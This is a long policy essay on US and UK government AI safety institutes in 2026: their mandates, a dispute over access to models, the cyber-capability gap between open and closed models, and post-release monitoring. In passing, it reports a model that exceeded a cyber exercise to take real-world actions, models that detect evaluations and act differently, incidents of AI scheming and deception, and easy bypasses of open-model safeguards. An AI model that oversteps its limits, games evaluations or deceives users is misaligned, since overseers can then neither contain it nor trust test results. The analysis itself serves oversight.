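On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another order, this one to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the order applies the term to AI in general. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

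By mid-October the centre had been renamed CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name, presumably because of this order. Its tasks hardly changed, and the more important change of 2026 was in what it published.

In June, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to another outlet, which cited several people familiar with the matter. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press wrote in the story carried by ABC News that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

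That description is too broad. The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out after the reported instruction, so the halt evidently did not cover every Chinese model. The centre has also continued to issue guidance:

- In October it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing advice on incidents involving AI, as NSA (2026) announced. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, counts ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting one.
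- Later that month the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks and its first through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
- On 24 November the centre published draft guidance on uplift studies, which the UK institute also runs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027.

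These documents help other evaluators, but the public cannot learn from them how dangerous a particular American model is. In 2026 the UK institute published cyber results for named American models, so British officials were giving the public more information about some of these models than American officials were.

### Who the centre answers to

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation for his departure. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

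The administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. The news agency cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The evidence is therefore limited, and an informal arrangement leaves few written records that could confirm the account.

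Critics fear that the White House could politicise judgements on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think that officials closer to Trump, who has taken a largely hands-off approach to AI safety, might gain more attention for the subject and perhaps more money.

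The centre could gain influence and lose independence at the same time, because a White House that listens to its findings may also want to control who else sees them. So far there is more evidence of lost independence. The reported halt to publications came months before the Associated Press described the new reporting line, which suggests that the administration could already restrict the centre through the Commerce Department. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect this without the reports. Evidence of greater influence would include a larger budget, a permanent director, or a case in which a developer changed its plans because of the centre's advice. None of these had appeared by the time of the Associated Press story.

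### The House bill

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice what Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

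Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the issue to delay the bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal status with rules for frontier models, limits on state AI laws and monitoring of AI's effects on the workforce.

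The bill had apparently not become law by late November, since NIST was still using the name CAISSI. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

The centre's mandate rests on executive decision, so it can be changed quickly but is not secure. Biden's administration could set up the institute within days of his order, and Trump's could produce a new testing framework in about two months, while Obernolte's bill was still pending five months after its committee vote. This speed is valuable because models change quickly. But the same freedom allowed Trump's administration to revoke the order behind the institute, and to redirect its work, reportedly stop some of its reports and give a central decision to the NSA. Companies and foreign partners cannot be sure that an arrangement with the centre will outlast the officials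 who made it.

The lack of a statute explains only part of this. The UK institute has no statute either, yet it kept most of its work through a change of government and a change of name. A statute passed by Congress would protect the US centre's independence only if it specified when the centre must publish results, what the centre may keep secret, and on what grounds an administration can dismiss its director.

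## The case for concentrating on frontier models, and the question of access

The British and American governments have both moved their institutes closer to national security and kept frontier testing at the centre of their work. Supporters of a narrow mandate favour a similar approach, in which a small technical body concentrates on the most serious dangers, where few others have the skills or information, and leaves other AI problems to other parts of government. This approach depends on early access to the newest models, which the UK institute temporarily lost in September 2026 after a request from the White House.

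### The arguments for a narrow mandate

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 said that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. If a dangerous ability appears in the most capable models before it spreads to cheaper ones, testers who focus on frontier models will see it first. The UK's institute (AISI) has found this pattern in cybersecurity. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, closed models, which customers can use only through an interface the developer controls, have always performed best on its cyber tests. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have followed some months behind.

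Researchers at Anthropic reason the same way. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note that the company restricted Mythos Preview in April because it expected other models to gain its ability to build complete, working cyberattacks. By September GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had that ability too. Anthropic has an interest in defending restricted release and criticising a rival. But in its own assessment, published on 17 September, the US centre also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

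This argument applies to harms that grow with a model's capability. It is weaker for bad medical advice or emotional dependence, which a cheap, outdated model can cause as easily as a new one.

Supporters also hold that only a state can combine model testing with secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats. A university can measure whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but its researchers rarely know which missing step has held back a real weapons programme. Intelligence agencies may know but can't tell outsiders. On its website, AISI says it focuses its evaluations on risks to "national security and public safety". Both governments have acted on this reasoning by having security agencies help design cyber tests.

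The case for state testers is stronger for weapons than for hacking, where outsiders also do useful work. The UK institute and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they used a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University to measure its skill at exploiting software flaws.

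Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, base their argument on the shortage of skilled people. They call the institute's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them, for example by making the institute a research funder (it already funds some research) or putting it in charge of introducing AI in public services. But they do want it to go beyond frontier testing by helping to build a British industry of private AI testers, and they accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate.

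The scarcity of cybersecurity specialists is a good reason not to have them spend half the week on surveys, but a weaker reason to avoid social research altogether, because economists and education researchers would do most of it. Adding these researchers would cost money and require managers' attention, but would take up few hours of the specialists' time.

The study of the first institutes by Araujo, Fort and Guest includes the argument that other agencies already deal with bias, consumer harm and jobs. Britain has a data protection regulator, an equality commission and a medicines regulator, all with legal powers that the institute lacks. A second body working on the same problems might duplicate their work or confuse companies about whom to answer to. The argument holds only if these agencies exist and understand AI well enough to do the job. Where they are weak, a narrow institute leaves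 these problems without adequate oversight.

Politicians have been more willing to support a security body than one with a broad social role. Parties disagree about fairness and online speech, but nearly all politicians agree that chatbots should not help people make nerve gas. British ministers stressed security when they renamed the UK institute, and the bill to write the US centre into law won votes from both parties in committee.

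That support has drawbacks. Once ministers describe an institute's subject as national security, security officials can claim a say over what it publishes and who sees its results. They can also treat the models as sensitive national assets, and every institute outside the developer's country could then lose the chance to test them early.

### Kinds of access

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a full copy of the model.

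| Kind of access | What evaluators can test | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | The released model, with its safeguards on | An account, under the developer's usual terms |
| Early checkpoint | A version close to the one that the developer will release | The developer's consent and, in practice, no objection from its government |
| Checkpoint with safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing blocks a request | Consent, plus a secure place to run the tests |
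| Permission to fine-tune | What an attacker could achieve by training the model further | Consent, which UK staff often lack |
| Downloaded weights | All of these, but only after the developer publishes the weights | Enough computing power |

The UK institute has had unusually deep access to some models. When its staff tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Staff had also connected it to the internet, as they usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. A government that asks for a model without safeguards has to be able to contain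 it, and a developer has good grounds to refuse a government that can't.

Early access is most useful when somebody can act on the results before release. The developer can fix a weakness, or security agencies can warn the people who run banks and power grids. If testers receive a model only a day or two before the public does, there is little time for either.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

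Some months before the dispute, the American government had begun to control who could use the most capable models. Over the summer it banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos because Commerce Department officials feared that users could bypass the model's guardrails. It later restored access. CNBC reported in July that the administration was choosing which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously made those choices themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

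At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, for the magazine Business Matters, that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Only a set of American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access. The UK institute still had early access to OpenAI's newest model, Astra, which it tested in the same week.

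Politico reported the White House's request on Thursday 24 September. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

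That last claim is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Astra three weeks earlier, unless US agencies had already finished with it. The report of the request still looks sound. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Politico relied on the senior official and one other person. A British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg the next day.

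What the companies did is less clear. Anthropic appeared to be complying, but both it and OpenAI declined to comment. On 22 September, two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models, and neither company answered his questions.

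Some later accounts say that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of the request. One is *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that also cites Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before Politico's report, so these accounts can be right only if the White House made its request well before the press found out. Anthropic may instead have acted on the earlier American controls, or on its own judgement of what the administration wanted.

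On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher's summary of the newspaper's account in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The UK institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

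Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it lasted at least five weeks for Mythos 5.1.

The White House's wish to test first is defensible. An American agency that finds a dangerous flaw may want to protect its own networks before telling anyone else, and a delay of a few days would do Britain little harm. But the reported request had no deadline. If American reviewers used the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows and the developer released the model straight afterwards, British testers would have no time to test it before release.

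British politicians have since sought legal powers. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British policy.

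A law would help against a developer that refuses access for its own reasons, but it would do less when the developer's home government wants it to refuse. A company ordered by Britain to hand over a model and told by the United States to withhold it would probably compare what it could lose in each country, and the leading developers have most of their staff, computers and legal exposure in the United States. The European Union has a larger market than Britain and can already impose fines, but it could face the same conflict.

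### States with less leverage than Britain

Britain had many advantages in this dispute. Bloomberg calls its institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British and American intelligence agencies work closely together. A British minister could also get a hearing in Washington. Most governments have none of these advantages. If one White House office can interrupt Britain's access, a smaller state would be unwise to found an institute whose value depends on similar access.

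A few countries might still obtain access. A government with a very large market, such as India's, has something to offer developers, and so does one whose experts can test for problems that the developer's own staff would miss. Even then, the agreement would depend on the continued goodwill of the company and probably of the company's home government.

A small state also loses less than Britain would by going without access to models before release. It could not stop a release whatever it found. When British testers report a weakness and the developer fixes it, users in Lagos and Lima benefit too, so another team that found the same weakness would add little. But the small state does lose time to warn its own banks, hospitals and power companies.

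Restricted release makes the loss greater. An institute without an agreement could once get access to a model by waiting until it went on sale, but waiting does not work for a model that only approved American organisations may use.

### What an institute can test without early access

An institute can buy access to released models through the same paid interfaces as other customers. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 at advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the usual ten runs would cost $850. The larger expense is paying specialists who can build such a network and interpret what the model did in it.

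Testing through a paid interface has drawbacks. The safeguards stay on, so evaluators may learn more about the filters than about the underlying model. A developer that monitors for misuse could also suspend testers' accounts because they keep asking for help with attacks. The questions pass through the developer's computers, so the test may not stay private, and the developer can change or withdraw the model during a study.

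Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Evaluators can run them on their own machines, keep the same version for years, fine-tune them and try to remove their safeguards. These safeguards may be minimal, since AISI found that they hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), but staff got past these refusals by asking again. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Evaluators anywhere can produce findings like these. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on a similar evaluation of the earlier GLM-5.2.

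Locally adapted systems are a third possibility. A health ministry may commission a chatbot for nurses, or a local firm may retrain an open-weight model to advise farmers. Foreign institutes have little reason to test these products and may not know that they exist. A small state has leverage here that it lacks with frontier developers, because it is often the buyer or the regulator. As a buyer, it can include in the contract a right to test the system, including before launch. An adapted system can also behave differently from the original model, so good test results for the original don't show that the local version is safe.

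### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an institute misses by working with open-weight models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. The UK institute measured this lag for cyber skills by looking for the earlier closed model that each open one matched. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company.

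| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Result on "The Last Ones" | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI estimates from these results that the leading open model lags by four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. Staff consider the network results weaker evidence because they have only a few such simulations. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, where the danger is greatest.

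The gap may not have kept shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry compares the later GLM-5.3 with closed models and finds a lag of six to seven months. Epoch AI uses its own index, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but both put the lag at a matter of months.

With a lag this short, an institute without developer agreements can still study fairly recent capabilities directly. It can learn which kinds of local computer systems a model could break into, train its staff on a model it fully controls, and repeat its tests whenever it likes. Low running costs also help, although the UK institute based its cost figures on list prices and ran the open models through other providers.

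The lag gives such an institute no warning, because criminals can download a model on the same day as its staff, and the developer cannot take it back. The months before that day help defenders who can already use the closed model or who hear from someone who has tested it. AISI describes this period as time for those defenders to prepare.

The UK comparison covered only cyber skills, so the same lag can't be assumed in chemistry, biology or other fields. The UK staff also declined to predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities of the same kind about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but that is a looser comparison than equal scores on the same tasks.

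### Relying on other countries' results

States without access to frontier models could use the findings of states that have it. Joint testing is one of the international network's founding priorities, and sharing results would be far cheaper than building another institute like the UK's. If the UK institute finds that a model can take over small, weakly defended networks, another government can tell its hospitals to install security updates without repeating the experiment.

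The UK institute publishes its trends report and its cyber results for named models, but it withholds its most sensitive findings. On its website, AISI promises to share findings with "allies", a narrower group than all governments and perhaps narrower than the network's ten members. In June 2026, the US centre reportedly stopped issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models.

The British and American institutes have tested several models together. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks but did better than GLM-5.2. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, neither government had to share privileged access. The joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 are a better precedent, since both institutes examined those models before release. All of these exercises involved two close allies with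 large technical teams. The network's first best-practice document explains how to run an evaluation, which helps a new member only once it has a model to test.

Membership of the network did not protect Britain in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold their models even though the United States was a member and Britain was the coordinator. A smaller member would gain more from a written agreement than from membership alone, provided the agreement specified which results the testing country would share, how soon, and whether they included confidential findings. Even such an agreement would fail whenever the testing country lost its own access to a model. British officials, for example, had no test results of their own to share on Mythos 5.1 while it was available only to American organisations.

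## The case for studying AI after it is released

Even if a government could test every new model before release, it would learn little from the tests about what happens once hospitals, schools and criminals use the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation concerned with the social effects of data and AI, made this argument in *Safety first?* (2024), published in May, when the UK AI Safety Institute was six months old. It holds that nobody can judge safety from a model alone, because harm also depends on the product built on the model, the people who use it and the setting.

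Its researchers compared AI with medicines. A drug regulator knows fairly well how patients will use a drug, so trials can show whether it is safe and whether it works. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. One company may build a homework helper on it and another a customer-service agent, so testing the model reveals little about either product. The comparison also implies that AI should be judged on whether it works, since a tool that doesn't work exposes people to its risks without any benefit.

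The Ada Lovelace Institute published its fuller research in July 2024 as *Under the radar?*, based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that evaluations help explore what a model can do but cannot establish that a system is safe in real conditions. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which it scores well. Interviewees said that test results did not always change what companies released.

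Sixteen interviews show what some specialists believe, but they don't measure how often tests fail. However, the US centre later reached a similar view of testing, under an administration that had promised not to regulate AI. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They call pre-release tests valuable but say that controlled testing environments "cannot account for real-world dynamics".

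### What the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to become part of a regulatory system. The UK institute's staff would work with the regulators of particular sectors to test AI products where people use them, and could begin with tools that the government was piloting, such as AI Red Box. Parliament would also give the institute and regulators new powers to demand models, training data and documents, including estimates of energy and water use, and to block a dangerous release.

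| Proposal in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test products in their settings, together with sector regulators | Adopted in part: the institute has worked with the Bank of England on AI agents in finance |
| Look beyond frontier models | Adopted in part: staff study popular products such as AI companions, but give priority to risks from frontier systems |
| Legal power to obtain models, training data and documents | Not granted: in October 2026 the government proposed a power to inspect AI companies and test their platforms |
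| Power to block a release or withdraw a product | Not granted |

Ministers never explicitly rejected the whole package, but they have not brought forward the AI legislation they promised. The complaint about early access is now somewhat weaker. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four main developers had failed to provide it. The government now reports agreements with all the major developers, though these proved fragile in September 2026.

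The plan would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, which is well above the UK institute's budget, and suggested that fees on industry might have to cover part of the cost.

Supporters of a narrow mandate object that regulators already do this work. The proposal reduces the overlap by having the institute supply technical methods while regulators contribute their legal powers and knowledge of their sectors. Regulators working separately can also miss a fault in a general-purpose model. If the same fault affects a bank, a clinic and a school, each regulator may see one odd case, and none is responsible for connecting the three. This division of work fails if regulators have no staff who can use the institute's results, so they still need strengthening even if the institute's mandate is broader.

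### What tests before release can miss

AI products keep changing after they are tested, so the Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a safety institute examines one version of a model while the public gets another with different safety features. Customers who fine-tune a model for a particular job can also override its safeguards, often without meaning to.

New tools can change the risk even when the model stays the same. A language model can draft a message about a payment, but it can make the payment only if someone connects it to an account. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a paper from the UK institute, argues that a model's tendency to misbehave leads to harmful actions only if the agent has tools to act. People outside the AI companies often build these tools first. An unofficial connection to Google Calendar appeared on a public software site in December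 2024, about four months before Anthropic offered one in its own product and eight months before OpenAI did.

AI systems can also cause problems in combination. Many agents run on the same few models, so one bad update could make many of them fail in the same way. Stein gives the example of banking agents that all withdraw their users' money at once and start a bank run. The paper describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far, but they are worth watching for.

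Other effects take too long to appear in a test before release. Emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a professional skill, for example, may develop over months. Evaluators who grade a model's answers to its user will also miss the effects on people who never use the system, such as the victim of a fraud that relied on a cloned voice, or a caller who can't reach an emergency line because automated calls have filled it.

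Models may also behave differently during tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises the evidence that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from ordinary use. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose. But in a few cases, a model detected the test and acted differently.

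Evaluators could close part of this gap by giving models more tools and running longer simulations. Studies after release have a worse limitation, because they find a harm only after somebody has suffered it. That may be acceptable for a poor homework helper, since schools can recover, but not for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A broader mandate should therefore add to frontier testing rather than replace it.

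### Incidents, surveys and audits

Collecting reports of failures is the most direct way to learn about them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this with support from the UK institute. Its researchers examined more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. They found 698 incidents in which an AI system appeared to scheme, for example by deceiving its user, and the number rose 4.9-fold over the period. The systems came from several companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Milli Chronicle, 2026).

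Such a collection proves that failures seen in laboratories also happen elsewhere, and it gives testers real cases to reproduce. It cannot show how common these failures are, because people post the strangest conversations and ignore dull ones, and because both the number of agents in use and public interest in their misbehaviour may have grown during those six months. Participants in the US centre's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report. Rao and colleagues also found that each incident database applies its own criteria. A legal duty to report, with one set of definitions, would help with these problems. It would be less useful for detecting harm spread thinly over thousands of people, because none of them would have a distinct incident to report.

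Surveys reach people who would never post a transcript. In July 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reported that AI users were increasingly turning to it for personal matters. In the UK AI Security Institute's own survey, 8% of people used AI weekly for emotional support or companionship. By repeating the same questions, researchers can follow a trend across the whole population and see which groups it affects most.

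Survey respondents can only report what they notice and remember. Surveys often fail to distinguish a chatbot that answers questions from an agent that takes actions, as Stein points out. They also don't establish cause, since lonely people may seek out chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonelier. The UK institute's election survey showed how many voters had consulted a chatbot, but it took a randomised experiment to find that chatbots informed people about as well as web search did.

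Auditors examine one product closely. They might read its records, test its safeguards, and watch what staff do with its answers. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) review of 30 AI agents was more limited, because it covered what companies disclose about the agents rather than how the agents behave. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* reports that nine of them had no documentation of guardrails against potentially harmful actions, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than just the model inside it. An agent's documentation may not reflect how well it behaves.

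Auditors who examine an AI system's behaviour need the operator's records and usually its consent, unless the buyer's contract includes a right to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's more recent work suggests that oversight is often much less thorough than such audits. Many approaches still rely on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

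### Usage data and the New Delhi commitments

Developers have the largest record of how people use AI, because every request to a closed model passes through their computers. Anthropic analyses conversations in aggregate with a tool called Clio, and OpenAI has published similar studies. Stein also cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Programming accounted for 58% of the text processed in that study. An institute could use such figures to decide what to investigate, such as a sudden rise in the number of people asking a chatbot about their medication.

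The figures provide much less information about consequences. A log may record that someone asked about chest pain, but not whether that person then saw a doctor. Rao and colleagues note that researchers using Clio cannot be certain why a user made a request, and that the patterns they find may not hold for another company's product. Privacy also limits the detail, because dividing the data more finely by place, age or occupation makes individuals easier to identify.

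At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, leading companies promised to publish more of this information. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced their pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February 2026. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same companies except Amazon and Cohere.

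The signatories made two voluntary promises:

- They will publish statistics from anonymised, aggregated usage data, to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, writes that they may share the data directly or through international collaborations.
- They will work together on evaluating AI in different languages and cultural contexts, and develop tools and benchmarks for languages and regions that existing tests neglect.

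The usage statistics are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, so no company has missed the deadline. The Asia Group expects the signatories to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme from the G7's work on AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for reports to be used in its next review.

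It is not yet clear what the companies have delivered. Even a new usage report would be weak evidence that the promise had worked, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published such analyses before the summit. Better evidence would be figures the companies had not released before, such as comparable statistics for many countries or data from a signatory that had previously published none. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomes the summit's emphasis on usage data and calls for standardised monitoring. Without a common standard, each company would choose its own categories, and researchers could not combine the results.

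No Chinese developer is on either list, which leaves a large gap for the many countries that use Chinese open-weight models. Signatures from Chinese developers would only partly fill it, because a developer gets no record of what people ask when a firm runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Rao and colleagues include the downstream effects of open-weight models among the things that are hard to monitor.

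A critic could reasonably object that an institute without legal powers will see only what companies choose to show it. The proposed British inspection power might help, but a right to test a platform does not necessarily include a right to its usage records. Legislation would not remove every obstacle, because activity logs often contain personal data that a company may not share without consent, and developers have promised confidentiality to their business customers. A regulator that already has a right to records in its own sector may obtain more records than an institute with a new general power. For now, institute staff have to rely on voluntary disclosure and public sources.

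### Monitoring through banks, hospitals and schools

UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, shows how much can be learned from public sources. It reports that the number of published agent tools grew from around 5,000 to 177,000 in about a year. Tools that let an agent act, rather than only read or analyse, rose from about a quarter of downloads to 65%. Packages of tools that could make payments increased from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, and many handled cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

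This gives regulators early notice of a change in the market, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost money. Stein had download figures for only a small share of the tools and could not see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. A bank's private tools do not appear in the data. To find losses, the Bank of England would have to compare these trends with records from the firms it supervises.

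Hospitals and schools also keep records that could reveal harm, such as readmissions, complaints and examination results. If errors rose soon after a hospital introduced an AI tool, that would be a reason to investigate but not proof that the tool was responsible, because the hospital's staffing or patients may have changed in the same months. Managers may not know how much AI their staff use, since employees sometimes use personal accounts. One participant in the American workshops said that getting a field study approved could take months.

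The UK institute has given these sectors lower priority. It set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people and organisations use frontier AI. UK AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities for the team: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. Education, healthcare and justice are among the other subjects the team is interested in monitoring.

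The ranking addresses a common objection, that the study of AI's effects has no natural limit. Once most people use AI, almost any social change could count as one of its effects. One of the US centre's categories, for example, covers whether a system promotes "human flourishing", and workshop participants wanted to know how to define impact. The British team takes on a subject only if current or near-term frontier systems could cause serious harm and staff can feasibly track and reduce it. The institute's trends report also left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

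These limits make the work manageable, but because they favour feasible subjects, they will tend to exclude slow and widely spread harms. Such harms are the hardest to track and among those that tests before release are most likely to miss. Smaller institutes would have to be even more selective. An office with 30 staff might manage one or two subjects, and would do best to choose those on which a ministry is about to make a decision.

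Results about public services also expose an institute to political pressure. A finding that a school programme has harmed pupils' learning embarrasses the minister who paid for it, so the government has more reason to suppress it than a finding that a new model can write malicious code, which mainly embarrasses the developer. A narrow mandate offers only limited protection, since the US centre reportedly had to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models even though that was its core work. The UK institute already funds outside researchers, and it could have them do the most sensitive studies under agreements, signed beforehand, that let them publish whatever they find.

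## The case for a different kind of institute in the Global South

The British proposals for a broader institute rely on capable regulators in each sector, some influence over AI developers and tens of millions of pounds a year. Few developing countries have all three. Most cannot affect how a company in California trains its next model, but they do decide whether a ministry buys a product built on it. Several researchers and advocates therefore argue that a developing country should design its own kind of institute instead of copying the British or American one.

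### Chaudhuri's proposal for India

Chaudhuri (2024), a former director of the think tank Carnegie India, set out an early version of this argument in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. The people he had talked to in government, industry and civil society were divided. Supporters thought that an institute on India's own terms could encourage other developing countries to follow and give the government testing skills it lacked. Sceptics feared that it would become another regulator when several ministries already had their own views on AI rules. Some also suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

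Chaudhuri proposed keeping the institute separate from regulation, which he would leave to the ministries. It would be based at a leading technology university or an incubator for new social projects. It would offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on AI for farming, water or health. They could adapt open language models using data from India and from countries with similar conditions. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans. He noted that charitable donors had already funded such centres in India.

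This plan would reassure the sceptics, and foreign visitors would probably find it easier to work at a university than in a ministry. But it is mainly a plan for developing useful AI. Chaudhuri wanted the centre to meet the safety needs named at Bletchley, but he did not describe any tests. He called his essay "a set of loose thoughts". Under his plan, an advice tool for farmers could be released without anyone checking its advice.

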